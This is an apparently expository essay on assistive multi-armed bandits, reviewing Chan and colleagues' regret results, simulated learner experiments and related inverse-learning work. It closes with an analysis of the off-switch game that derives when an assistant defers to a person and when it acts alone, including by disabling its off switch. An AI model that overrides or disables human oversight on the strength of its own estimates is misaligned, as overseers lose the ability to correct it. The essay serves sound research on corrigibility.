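The true regret is lower than this. The score S is a random walk that drifts downwards, and one can calculate exactly how many rounds it is expected to spend at zero or above. The answer, which isn't in Chan and colleagues' paper, is

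f* / (f* − f_i)² − 1

For the first human this is 39 rounds per wrong arm, so the total regret is at most 78. For the epsilon-optimal human the total is at most 0.3. The proposition's bound is too high by a factor of about four for the first human and about ten for the epsilon-optimal human.

For the three noisily optimal lunch customers, whose wrong dishes cost 1 and 10, the two calculations give:

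| Human | Average loss per lunch when alone | Chan and colleagues' bound on total regret | Random-walk bound on total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 0.27 | 23 | 6.1 |
| Epsilon-optimal, ε = 0.1 | 0.37 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Lopsided (50% curry, 49% salad) | 4.91 | 198,000 | 50,000 |

The assistant's total loss with the lopsided human is finite but large. After 1,000 lunches, the chance that salad leads the count is still more than one in three. Without help, the human would take about 10,000 lunches to lose 50,000.

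An assistant does well almost at once with a more careful human. Chan and colleagues simulated a bandit with four arms that each give a reward of 0 or 1, with the chance of a 1 drawn at random for each arm. Over 50 rounds, an epsilon-optimal human with ε = 0.1 who plays alone has an expected regret of 1.5. A neural network that they trained to assist this human raised the total reward by 1.46, nearly all of the possible gain. A network that they trained to assist an expert learner, who explores the arms close to optimally, lowered this human's reward by 3.09, about twice the expected loss from the human's own mistakes.

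### Why an ordinary bandit is harder in the long run

In an ordinary bandit the player sees the rewards but has nobody to advise them. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) gives the classic result of Lai and Robbins, that such a player's regret grows at least in proportion to

Σ σ² log T / Δ_i

where σ measures how much the rewards vary around their averages. Logarithmic growth is slow (going from a thousand rounds to a million only doubles it), but it never stops. The player learns about an arm only by pulling it, and pulling a worse arm costs something. If they stopped testing the arms that looked worse, they might abandon the best arm for good after an unlucky start.

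The assistant doesn't face this trade-off because the human makes a suggestion every round, whichever arm the assistant pulls. The assistant therefore keeps gaining evidence without giving up reward.

Extra knowledge can have the same effect in an ordinary bandit. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) shows that a player who knows the best arm's average reward, and a lower limit on the smallest gap, can keep total regret finite. Knowing only the gap isn't enough. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016) gives an algorithm that keeps regret finite using only the best arm's average reward. A player who knows that the best dish is worth 10 can rule out a dish averaging 9 without going back to the others to compare. The assistant in Chan and colleagues' problem knows that the best arm is the one the human picks most often, though it doesn't know any of the rewards.

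The result also depends on who acts when. Chan and colleagues consider two variants:

- In the turn-taking version, the human and the assistant pull arms alternately. The assistant can't correct the human's turns, so a human who keeps making mistakes keeps losing reward on half the rounds, even after the assistant has identified the best arm.
- In the pre-emptive version, the assistant either pulls an arm itself or lets the human pull one, and it sees the human's choice only if it lets them act. Now each observation costs the human's average loss. To keep the chance of a lasting mistake down to about 1 in T, the assistant needs a number of observations proportional to log T, so the logarithm comes back.

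Chan and colleagues conclude from the finite bound that assisting a noisily optimal human is significantly easier than solving an ordinary bandit. This is true over a long enough run, but may not be over any period that matters. Someone who could taste the food would need only a few lunches to discover that the salad is much worse than the curry, while an assistant that counts the lopsided human's requests needs thousands.

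### How the pattern of errors changes the bound

Whether the assistant has more trouble when two arms are close in value depends on how the human errs. Chan and colleagues take the frequencies as given, but putting the two standard error models into their bound shows the difference.

Take two arms separated by a gap Δ. When there are only two arms, f* and f_i add up to 1, so (√f* − √f_i)² = 1 − 2√(f* f_i). For a Boltzmann human this equals

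1 − 1/cosh(βΔ/2) ≈ β²Δ²/8 for small Δ

where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^−x. Dividing Δ by this gives a bound of about 8/(β²Δ), which grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Halving the gap halves the cost of each wrong pull, but it also makes the human's choices more even, and the assistant then needs four times as many rounds to see which arm is ahead.

An epsilon-optimal human picks the better arm equally often however small the gap Δ is. With ε = 0.1, the frequencies are 95% and 5%, and the bound is 1.77Δ, so it shrinks in proportion to the gap.

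| Gap Δ | Bound, Boltzmann human with β = 1 | Bound, epsilon-optimal human with ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 800 | 0.018 |

The assistant follows the same rule in both columns, so it doesn't need to know which kind of human it has. But knowing that the human is noisily optimal isn't enough for a designer to predict how much the assistant will lose, because the loss also depends on which kind of human it is.

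### Finite regret without a uniform guarantee

The proposition guarantees a finite bound on total regret for each noisily optimal human. It gives no single bound for all of them, because the bound goes to infinity as the rate at which the human picks the runner-up approaches the rate at which they pick the best arm.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that if the frequencies of two answers differ by δ, it takes on the order of 1/δ² samples to tell reliably which is more common. When δ is 0.01, that is about 10,000 samples. With fewer samples, the vote fails in some cases with a probability that doesn't shrink.

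For any number of rounds T, there is a noisily optimal human who is unhelpful for that long. Suppose there are two arms with a gap of 1, and the human picks the better one more often by a margin of 1/√T, which for T = 10,000 is a split of 50.5% to 49.5%. By a normal approximation, the most-frequent-arm rule then pulls the wrong arm in about a quarter of the T rounds, and this fraction is about the same for every large T. No cleverer rule would help, because the assistant sees only the suggestions, and any rule that did better with this human would do worse with one who had the opposite preference and the same error rate.

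The stronger assumption that the human is Boltzmann can remove the problem. A Boltzmann human can be this close to an even split only if the gap Δ is small, and then each mistake loses little reward. Over T rounds with two arms, the regret can't exceed ΔT, and a slightly tighter sum in the last step of the proof shows that it can't exceed 8/(β²Δ) either. Together, these bounds limit the regret to √(8T)/β. For β = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 283 for any gap, compared with about 2,600 for the human with the 50.5% split and a gap of 1.

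We can also get a uniform guarantee by assuming a minimum margin between how often the human picks the best arm and how often they pick any other. If that margin is at least 10 percentage points, the random-walk formula limits wrong pulls to fewer than 100 per wrong arm.

### When the human's errors are not independent

The second step of the proof multiplies t identical factors, which is valid only if the human's choices in different rounds are independent, but people often repeat their choices. Suppose the human with frequencies of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 asks for the same arm as in the previous round with probability 0.9 and otherwise chooses afresh. The long-run frequencies don't change, but the suggestions come in streaks, so each one carries much less information. The expected regret is still finite but roughly 19 times as high. If the human repeats their first suggestion forever, the assistant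 effectively has a single observation, which is wrong with probability 0.6 and is never corrected.

Chan and colleagues have a weaker result that covers the streaky human. Their third proposition is that if the human picks the best arm most often in the long run, the most-frequent-arm rule makes the team consistent, meaning that average regret per round goes to zero. This is because after some point the best arm is always the human's most frequent choice, so the assistant always pulls it and adds no more regret. The proposition gives no bound on how long this takes.

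### When preferences change

The rule gives a request from last year the same weight as one from this morning. If a person who wanted curry comes to prefer soup, and makes mistakes at the same rate as before, soup needs about as long to catch up in the count as the preference for curry lasted, whether that was 100 days or ten years.

The obvious fix is to count only recent requests, but then the assistant's total regret is no longer finite. If a person picks the better of two dishes 70% of the time and the assistant counts the last 50 days, the Chernoff bound implies that the worse dish leads or ties on at most 1.5% of days. This error rate is small but never falls to zero, so the regret keeps growing for as long as the person keeps ordering.

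### When the commonest choice is a mistake

If the human suggests the best arm exactly as often as another, the arm with the most suggestions keeps changing, and the assistant never settles on one. If they suggest a worse arm more often than the best one, the assistant settles on the worse arm.

The soup-lover from the lunch example orders soup 60% of the time and the better curry 40%, so without an assistant they lose 0.6 per lunch on average. With an assistant that follows the most-frequent-arm rule, they soon get soup every day and lose 1 per lunch. They only got curry because their choices were inconsistent, and the assistant removes that inconsistency.

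More data makes this worse. Li and Long prove that the same exponential bound holds with the arms exchanged, so when a wrong answer is the most common, the right answer's chance of winning the vote shrinks exponentially. For the soup-lover, the chance that curry has caught up in the count is below 2% after 200 lunches. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that, in the long run, a vote among a language model's repeated answers almost surely settles on the single most common one, so the vote is right only if that answer is correct.

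Li and Long also checked how often this happens with language models. They sampled nine answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from two models. A wrong answer got more votes than the correct one on 28.4% of the problems for one model and 27.2% for the other. A vote over noisy choices can therefore fail on a large minority of questions, though these figures don't measure how often people's most common choice is a mistake.

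An assistant needs some other source of information to correct a mistake that the human makes most of the time. Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, study a simulated human who avoids risky arms even when they pay more on average. They point out that earlier assistance methods would only learn to copy such a bias. Their assistant has a mathematical model of the bias, with the correct parameters. It also sees a label for the kind of reward each pull produces, but not how much the human values that reward. It infers these values from the human's choices, using the model to account for the bias, and then chooses without the bias.

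Even with this help, the gains were small. In a two-armed bandit where the risky arm was better, the human earned 81.98 alone over 300 rounds and 84.12 with the assistant, while an unbiased player earned 100.44. The improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.058). This human was also still learning about the arms. Koller and colleagues suggest that the bias affected which arms the human explored, an effect the assistant didn't correct.

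### Chan's later view of the result

Lawrence Chan reviewed his own paper in 2026 and called the first proposition rather trivial. In his view it is mainly an exercise to check that one understands the set-up, since it is easy to infer the best action when a person almost always suggests it.

Chan (2026) recalls in *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* that the reviewers who rejected a 2018 version asked what the practical lessons were and whether there were any theorems. He wrote up the theory later that year, after narrowing the project to bandits. He also thinks nobody in AI safety has really built on the paper.

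His description fits the epsilon-optimal human, whose preference is obvious after a few requests. But the proposition also covers people who suggest the best arm 40% of the time, and the lopsided human, for whom the result is just as easy to prove but much less useful. For Chan, the real difficulty of the assistive bandit arises when the human doesn't yet know which arm is best.

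## A bandit whose human player is still learning

Suppose the person has never eaten at the restaurant. They can only find out how much they like a dish by eating it, and the same dish can be good one day (a reward of 1) and bad the next (a reward of 0). The curry is good 70% of the time and the soup 50% of the time, but the person doesn't know this yet.

A learner's early orders depend heavily on luck. Three times in ten the first curry is bad, and a sensible person may then switch to soup even though the curry is better. They may also order a dish they don't expect to like, just to find out. These errors aren't independent from one day to the next, because each request depends on all the meals so far, and the assistant chooses the meals. A learner therefore meets neither condition of the proof of finite regret for a noisily optimal human, which needed independent requests and a best arm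 that was the favourite from the first day.

Chan and colleagues argue that helping a learner is at least as hard as playing an ordinary bandit. The assistant learns about the rewards only through the human, so it can never know more about them than a player who sees them directly. The team's regret must therefore grow at least logarithmically, as it does for a lone player. An assistant can always match the human by obeying every request, so the question is when it can do better.

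### Exploring on the person's behalf

A learner can't favour the best arm before they know which one it is, but they can favour the arm that has done best so far. Chan and colleagues call a human noisily greedy if

P(human suggests the arm with the highest average reward so far) > P(human suggests arm i) for every other arm i.

This is noisy optimality using the human's own averages instead of the true ones, and it also does not specify the pattern of errors. Someone who has had three good curries out of four and one good soup out of two must be more likely to ask for curry than soup, but the split could be 55% to 45% or 95% to 5%.

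A noisily greedy person may still give up on the best dish after a few bad meals. In their second proposition, Chan and colleagues show that an assistant can prevent this by sometimes ordering dishes the person didn't request. For each arm, the assistant sets aside rounds that become rarer but never stop, and in all other rounds it pulls the arm requested most often. For example, it could order curry on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and soup on the day after each of these. These exploration days make up 2% of all days by day 10,000, and only 0.2% by day 1,000,000.

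Because each dish keeps being served, the person's average for it converges to its true value. Eventually curry's average stays the highest, so the person asks for curry more often than any other dish. Curry then overtakes soup in the count, and the assistant orders curry every day except those set aside for exploration. Average regret per round goes to zero, so the team is consistent.

As with the most-frequent-arm rule, the assistant doesn't have to know how noisy the person is or see any rewards. But consistency is a much weaker guarantee than finite regret. With the schedule above, the number of times the assistant deliberately orders the worse dish grows with the square root of the number of days, which is much faster than a logarithm. The argument also requires the person's lean towards their current favourite to stay above some minimum. If it faded over time, the count might never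 settle.

### How counting requests can stop a person from learning

Without the exploration days, this assistant would follow the most-frequent-arm rule, which keeps total regret finite when the human is noisily optimal. A greedy learner always asks for the arm with the best average so far. In their fourth proposition, Chan and colleagues prove that a team with such a human can be inconsistent under the same rule, because it may settle on a worse arm for good. Their proof uses a "1½-arm bandit", in which the human knows the value of one arm but not the other.

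Let the soup be the known arm, so the person knows that it is good half the time. They start with curry and keep asking for it as long as at least half of their curries have been good. The assistant orders the dish the person has requested most often, including today's request, and follows today's request if there is a tie.

- On day 1 the person asks for curry and gets it. With probability 0.3, it is bad.
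- On day 2 the curry's average is 0, so the person asks for soup. The count is tied at one each, and the assistant orders soup.
- On day 3 the person has no new information about the curry, so they ask for soup again. Soup now leads by two requests to one.

Nothing can change after this, because the person can't learn about curry by eating soup. The team loses an average of 0.2 per lunch forever. A run of bad curries later can have the same result, and altogether the team gets stuck on soup about a third of the time.

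A greedy person would do slightly worse alone, giving up on curry 43% of the time. The assistant helps a little because its count sometimes leads it to keep choosing curry for a few days after the person has asked for soup, and some of those curries are good enough to change the person's mind.

The rule harms a person more if they would have explored. An epsilon-greedy learner makes the same random slips as an epsilon-optimal human, but otherwise asks for the dish with the best average so far. With ε = 0.1 and two dishes, the learner asks for the less favoured dish on 5% of days. If their first curry is bad, they will typically try another within a few weeks. In the long run they eat curry 95% of the time and lose only 0.01 per lunch.

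The assistant treats those occasional requests for curry as mistakes and orders soup instead, so the person may never get a second curry. The team gets stuck on soup at least a quarter of the time, which makes the average long-run loss at least 0.05 per lunch, five times what the person would lose alone. The assistant can't detect the problem from the requests, because someone who is stuck asks for soup 95% of the time, exactly like an epsilon-optimal human who actually prefers soup.

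Chan and colleagues describe the errors of learners as "stateful and self-reinforcing". Random slips average out over many rounds, but an early misjudgement can persist if the assistant withholds the experience that would correct it.

### A poor player who is easy to help

Another simple learner follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift. They repeat the last dish if it was good, and otherwise switch to another at random. If the curry is good 70% of the time and the soup 50%, the person eats curry on only 62.5% of days in the long run. They lose an average of 0.075 per lunch compared with always eating curry, and this loss doesn't shrink with experience because they switch to soup after every bad curry.

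The assistant can work out every reward it did not see from what this person asks for next. If it ordered soup yesterday, a request for soup today means yesterday's soup was good, and a request for anything else means it was bad. The assistant can therefore follow any strategy available to a player who sees the rewards. From this, Chan and colleagues derive their fifth proposition, that some assistant can make the team's regret as low as is possible in an ordinary bandit with rewards of 0 and 1.

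The person doesn't even have to choose sensibly. Chan and colleagues also describe a human who suggests one arm after every good reward and another after every bad one, whatever those arms are worth. This strategy would work very badly if the person played alone, but it gives the assistant the same information.

The result depends on rewards having only two values. Someone who would rate their meals from 0 to 10 can't express the rating through a choice between two dishes. The assistant also has to know which rule the person follows, and assuming noisy optimality instead works badly here. Suppose the soup is good 60% of the time instead of 50%. Alone, the person would eat curry 57% of the time, so their most frequent choice would be the right one. But once they have requested soup more often than curry, an assistant that follows the most-frequent-arm rule orders soup, and the person asks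 for it again 60% of the time because it was good, so soup's lead tends to grow. If the first request is random, the team ends up on soup forever in a third of cases. The person's most frequent request depends on what the assistant has been ordering, so it can't be predicted from how they choose when alone.

### How much information the requests must carry

The sixth proposition generalises the idea that a good teammate is informative. The measure is mutual information, the average reduction in the assistant's uncertainty about the best arm from seeing the requests. Identifying one of N equally likely arms takes log₂ N bits, so four arms need 2 bits. If the assistant pulls a wrong arm in round t with probability at most f(t), Chan and colleagues prove that

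information in the requests up to round t ≥ (1 − f(t)) log₂ N − 1.

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how often anyone can guess correctly from incomplete information. In this case the inequality gives

information ≥ log₂ N − H(f) − f log₂(N − 1)

where H(f) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the assistant's choice is right. H(f) is never more than 1, and Chan and colleagues replace it with 1 to get a simpler formula. This makes little difference with many arms but a great deal with few. For an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, the two versions require:

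| Arms | Bits needed to name the best arm | Chan and colleagues' bound | Bound with H(f) kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.37 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 8.0 | 8.53 |

With two arms, the simpler bound is never positive, and information can't be negative, so the bound rules nothing out. With four arms, the bound is positive only if the assistant is right more than half the time.

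A corollary sets the same minimum for the information that the requests carry about the human's past pulls and rewards. If a person's requests don't depend on what they have experienced, the assistant can't use them to learn about that experience. Chan and colleagues conclude that the team has to sample every arm often enough for the human to have useful information to pass on. An assistant that in every round pulls the arm it currently guesses is best can't, in general, keep regret growth logarithmic.

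### The simulated experiments

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in the four-armed, 50-round bandit they used for the epsilon-optimal human. It is a "Beta-Bernoulli" bandit, in which each arm's chance of paying 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A player who always pulled the best arm would earn 40 on average and one who chose at random would earn 25. They simulated five kinds of learner:

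- an epsilon-greedy learner, with ε = 0.1;
- a win-stay-lose-shift learner;
- Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far;
- the upper-credible-limit policy, which favours arms that might plausibly be good and adds Boltzmann-style noise, and which other researchers have used to model people in bandit tasks;
- the Gittins index policy, which is the optimal way to learn when the game never ends and later rewards count for less.

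One experiment tested inference alone. An observer saw five choices by the human and estimated the four arms' values, either with the correct model of the learner or by assuming that the human was epsilon-optimal. The score was the log of the probability density the observer assigned to the true values. An observer would score 0 before seeing any choices, so a negative score means that seeing them made the estimate worse.

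In the main experiment, Chan and colleagues trained assistants that were recurrent neural networks, which keep a memory of earlier rounds. Each assistant saw the human's requests and its own past pulls but not the rewards. The training procedure could use the rewards because the games were simulated. It used policy optimisation, which adjusts a network to make successful actions more likely, on 100 batches of 5,000 games. Chan and colleagues then averaged the results over 100,000 games.

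| Learner | Inference score, correct model | Inference score, assumed epsilon-optimal | Change in reward, correct model | Change in reward, assumed epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 | +2.43 | +1.28 |
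| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The changes in reward are relative to what the learner earns alone over the 50 rounds. Assuming epsilon-optimality made the observer do worse for every learner, and for three of them the observer would have done better to ignore the choices. Four of the five learners earned less with assistants trained on an epsilon-optimal human than they did alone.

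An assistant that models the human as epsilon-optimal, with ε = 0.1, assigns a 92.5% probability to the requested arm being the best after one request and 99.8% after two identical requests, so it has good reason to commit at once. But a learner's first request is a guess, and they may repeat it only because the first pull happened to pay off.

This experiment tests epsilon-optimality with a particular ε, a much stronger assumption than noisy optimality. An assistant that assumed only noisy optimality would have less reason to commit after two requests. But the stuck epsilon-greedy diner shows that waiting for more requests doesn't solve the problem if the assistant also withholds the curry.

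With the correct model, assistance significantly helped all four learners that play suboptimally alone. The win-stay-lose-shift team had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. In theory it could have matched the optimum, but Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect training. They also attribute the Gittins learner's worse results with assistance to imperfect training, since an assistant could have matched the learner's unassisted performance by obeying every request.

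They also paired each learner with assistants trained on the wrong kind of learner. In 16 of these 20 pairings, the team did better than with the assistant that assumed epsilon-optimality, but in 11 of the 20 the learner would have done better alone. The epsilon-greedy learner benefited only from an assistant trained on epsilon-greedy learners. That assistant also helped the most types of learner, raising the reward of all but the Gittins learner. A designer therefore needs to know how the user learns, not just that they are learning.

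More informative learners were easier to help, as the information bound suggests. Chan and colleagues measured how much information the learner's first five requests gave about the best arm, and found a correlation of −0.82 with the team's regret across a range of learners, including less random versions of epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. Learners whose choices were less random tended to be easier to help, since their requests depended more on the rewards they had seen.

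### Explore, observe, exploit

The assistant's strategy is easiest to see in the pre-emptive version of the game, where it has to give up a turn to see what the human would choose. With a learner, the trained assistant went through three phases:

1. It explored, pulling the arms about equally often so that the human could form a good estimate of each.
2. It observed, letting the human choose in order to find out which arm they now preferred.
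3. It exploited, pulling that arm for the remaining rounds.

The assistant for an epsilon-optimal human skipped the exploration because that human already knows the arms. In practice, this makes a noisily optimal person's requests worth counting from the first day, whereas a learner has to try the options first.

Chan and colleagues repeated their comparison in this version and in the turn-taking one. In both, an assistant with the correct model of the human reduced the regret of the epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners. The win-stay-lose-shift learner worked less well with the assistant than before, because the assistant could no longer see which arm the human would choose without letting the human pull it. An assistant that assumed the human was epsilon-optimal was again worse than no assistant in almost every case.

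### Later work on inferring rewards from learners

The assistive bandit assumes that the assistant wants to act, but later researchers have mostly studied observers who want to know what a learner values. Exploration can help these observers. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) point out that the time at which a learner stops trying an arm is evidence of how bad that arm is. A learner who drops the salad after three meals and the soup after thirty has shown that the salad is much worse. An epsilon-optimal human picks every wrong dish equally often, so their choices don't reveal how bad each one is.

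Guo and colleagues prove that how much an observer can learn about the arms' values is limited by how much the learner explores. The observer's error in estimating an arm's value can't in general shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner pulls that arm, so halving the error takes at least four times as many pulls. Efficient learners are hard to learn from because they rarely try bad arms. For two common families of bandit algorithm, Guo and colleagues give estimators that achieve the best possible rate, but the observer has to know which algorithm the learner is using.

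They show why with a learner who tries arms at random for a fixed period, about 100 rounds in a game of 1,000, and then commits to whichever arm did best. This learner's average regret goes to zero as the game gets longer. But the random choices don't depend on the rewards at all, and the later ones show only which arm did best, so an observer can't tell from them whether that arm was slightly or vastly better than the others.

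Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If the observer knows only that the learner's average regret goes to zero, it can identify the best action but not the sizes of the rewards. Their proof uses a learner who always takes the same action. That learner has zero regret whether the action is the only good one or all actions are equally good, so the observer can't tell these cases apart. They also show that the observer can find the best action by assuming it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret is then at most 1 more than the learner's. An assistant that acted on these guesses would just repeat the learner's previous action, so this result doesn't help the learner to improve.

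The observer can recover the sizes of the rewards under the stronger assumption that the learner follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β and has estimates that converge to the truth. It takes the logarithm of how often the learner has chosen each action, subtracts the average of these logarithms, and divides by β. If the learner's estimates converge quickly enough, the observer's average error goes to zero, although the bound on this error gets worse when the learner very rarely chooses some action.

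*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) estimates what the learner currently believes the rewards are, rather than the true rewards. It considers learners who choose each arm with roughly the probability that it is the best. One version calculates this probability from the learner's estimate for the arm and their uncertainty σ about it, using the bell curve. In that version, a learner who is equally uncertain about two dishes (σ = 0.3) and picks curry 84% of the time must believe that the curry is better by 0.6.

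The method stops working once the learner has nearly made up their mind. In the same example, choosing curry 99.9% of the time implies a believed gap of 1.85, and choosing it 99.99% of the time implies 2.23. An observer would need thousands of choices to tell these two learners apart. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring. They tested the method only on simulated learners. In one experiment, each learner kept the same choice probabilities for at least 500 rounds at a time so that the observer could measure them, but a person still learning which lunch they prefer would not stay the same for that long.

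Other work extends the idea to tasks with many states, where the learner gradually adjusts a whole policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward that best explains the policy's successive changes, and assumes the observer can see the policy's parameters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the learner's states and actions, but assumes a particular learning algorithm with a known learning rate. These assumptions are reasonable for software but hard to justify for a person.

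Recommender systems are closer to the original assistance problem, because the system decides what the user gets to try. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) considers a user who rejects an item only when another looks clearly better from their experience so far. The system observes the rejections but not the rewards. To find the best item with a probability of error δ, it needs a number of recommendations proportional to 1/δ, and the paper proves that no system can improve on this rate. Reducing the chance of error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many recommendations. For the same reduction, a system that observed the rewards would need only about 1.5 times as many, as would an assistant that counted the requests of a noisily optimal human. The extra recommendations are needed because the system has to wait until the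 user's judgement is reliable.

In a second paper, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) model a more general user. They describe a "vicious circle" like the one in the curry example, in which a user rejects the best item because of a wrong estimate and so never gets the experience to correct it. They argue that random noise is the wrong model for these errors, because they depend on what the system recommended earlier. Their algorithm offers two items at a time, and its regret grows roughly as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is larger for users who learn more slowly. Over 10,000 rounds, this term is about 100 when γ is close to 0 and about 4,000 when γ is 0.4. At γ = 0.5 the user's estimates may never converge, and the system can't learn either.

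### Chan's assessment in 2026

In his review, Chan still thought the core idea was good. People often discover what they want only by experiencing it, and an assistant that ignores this may stop them from finding out. He considered the fourth proposition the paper's main result. He was less impressed by the fifth, which the paper presents as surprising but he now finds fairly obvious. He thought the sixth was largely there to show that the work was competent.

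His main criticism is that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. He thinks narrowing the project to bandits removed most of what made it worthwhile. This criticism matters less for the fourth proposition than for the others, because one known dish and one unknown dish are enough to show that counting requests can fail, and a more complicated world wouldn't make that rule safe. The positive results are more fragile. The fifth proposition needs rewards with only two values, and the second needs an assistant that can keep ordering unwanted dishes without doing much harm, which is a reasonable assumption for lunch but not for decisions like surgery.

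Chan also points out that the paper doesn't explain how to build an assistant that accounts for learning. It trains networks on simulated humans whose learning rules the designers already know. The losses from using the wrong rule show how much knowing the right one matters, and later methods for inferring rewards mostly depend on similar knowledge.

Chan attributes the lack of follow-up in AI safety mainly to assistance games being too hard to apply to large models. By 2022, developers had settled on learning from human feedback, a simpler approach that doesn't model people's uncertainty about what they want. Chan's explanation is largely right about practice, but research on assistance games has continued. *AssistanceZero* scales them to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* allows the human's preferences to change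 from round to round. Both assume that the human knows their current preferences, so neither addresses the part of the problem that Chan's paper introduced.

The bandit paper has had some direct follow-up outside those games. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Anca Dragan, one of its co-authors, worked with Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues on a robot that models how its human operator learns and uses that model to help them get better at controlling it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the assistive bandit the closest work to their own. They leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the learner as well as watching, the question Chan and colleagues started with.

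The hardest criticism to answer is that the paper has no data from real people, even on a toy task. Of the five simulated learners, only the upper-credible-limit policy came from research on how people play bandits. It was also the only one to benefit from an assistant that assumed epsilon-optimality, gaining 1.28 over 50 rounds, though it gained 2.43 from an assistant with the correct model. The experiments therefore show that mistaking a learner for a noisily optimal human can do harm, but not that it usually would with real people.

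## Obeying or overruling a person who sometimes errs

An assistant that infers what a person wants will sometimes disagree with what the person tells it to do. If people never made mistakes, it could simply obey. Since they do, it has to judge whether the person or its own estimate is more likely to be wrong, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In one of two models of this judgement, the person gets a single chance to stop an action. In the other, the person gives orders round after round while the assistant learns from those orders.

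### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, consider an assistant that is about to do something for a person, such as book a hotel. The booking is worth U to the person, who knows U. The assistant wants U to be high but has only a probability distribution over it. It has three possible moves:

- act at once, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
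- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person either approves, which is worth U, or switches the assistant off, which is worth 0.

Acting at once stands for anything that takes the decision away from the person, including disabling the off switch.

A rational person approves the action if U is at least 0 and vetoes it otherwise, so good actions go ahead and bad ones don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the other two moves, and that it is strictly better if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

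Deferring to a person can be worth more than acting at once, even for a confident assistant. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant called Rob thinks a hotel is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to a woman called Alice, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves 90% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

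The result depends on the person's answer being linked to U. If lightning triggered the off switch, for example, the switch would be as likely to go off for a good action as for a bad one, and waiting would never beat the better of the other two moves.

### A person who errs at a constant rate

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever is at stake. For an epsilon-optimal human choosing between two options, this probability is half the ε that defines their policy. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) work out the value of each move for any belief about U and any probability of error. The condition for deferring follows from their approach, though they don't state it in this form.

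Let P be the average gain from the action, counting losses as zero, and M the average loss, counting gains as zero. The three moves are worth

- act at once: P − M
- switch off: 0
- defer: (1 − ε)P − εM

because a person who errs approves only a share 1 − ε of the good actions and lets through a share ε of the bad ones. Deferring beats acting if ε < M/(P + M), and beats switching off if ε < P/(P + M). It is therefore the best move when

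ε < min(P, M) / (P + M).

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −1. P is 0.9 and M is 0.1, so the assistant should defer if the person is wrong less than 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 0.8. Deferring is worth 0.85 if the person errs 5% of the time, but only 0.7 if they err 20% of the time. At the 20% error rate, more than two-thirds of the vetoes would be mistakes, because the person sees nine good actions for every bad one.

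With equal stakes on both sides, the limit is the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong. With unequal stakes, it can be much stricter or looser. In the hotel example, P is 40.5 and M is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If an action has a 99% chance of gaining 1 and a 1% chance of losing 99, P and M are equal, so the assistant should defer to anyone who is right more than half the time.

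If the assistant is certain of U, either P or M is zero, so the limit is also zero and the assistant has no reason to defer to anyone who ever errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any pattern of errors. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has no uncertainty about its task and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

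Wängberg and colleagues also allow wrong vetoes and wrong approvals to have different rates. When the assistant already favours acting, wrong vetoes cause most of the harm. In the 90% case, for example, someone who approves 40% of bad actions is still worth asking if they veto fewer than about 7% of good ones.

### When errors become rarer as the stakes rise

The constant-rate condition is a special case of a simpler rule. Let L be the average loss from the person's mistakes, counting both the good actions they veto and the bad ones they approve. Deferring is then worth P − L, and subtracting the value of the assistant's best alternative gives

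incentive to defer = min(P, M) − L.

The term min(P, M) is what the assistant would lose on average by acting on its own best guess rather than on knowledge of U. The assistant should therefore leave the decision to the person if the person's mistakes would lose less on average than its own, and otherwise decide for itself.

Under Boltzmann choice, the person approves with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)). The table uses an action worth +v with probability 90% and −v with probability 10%.

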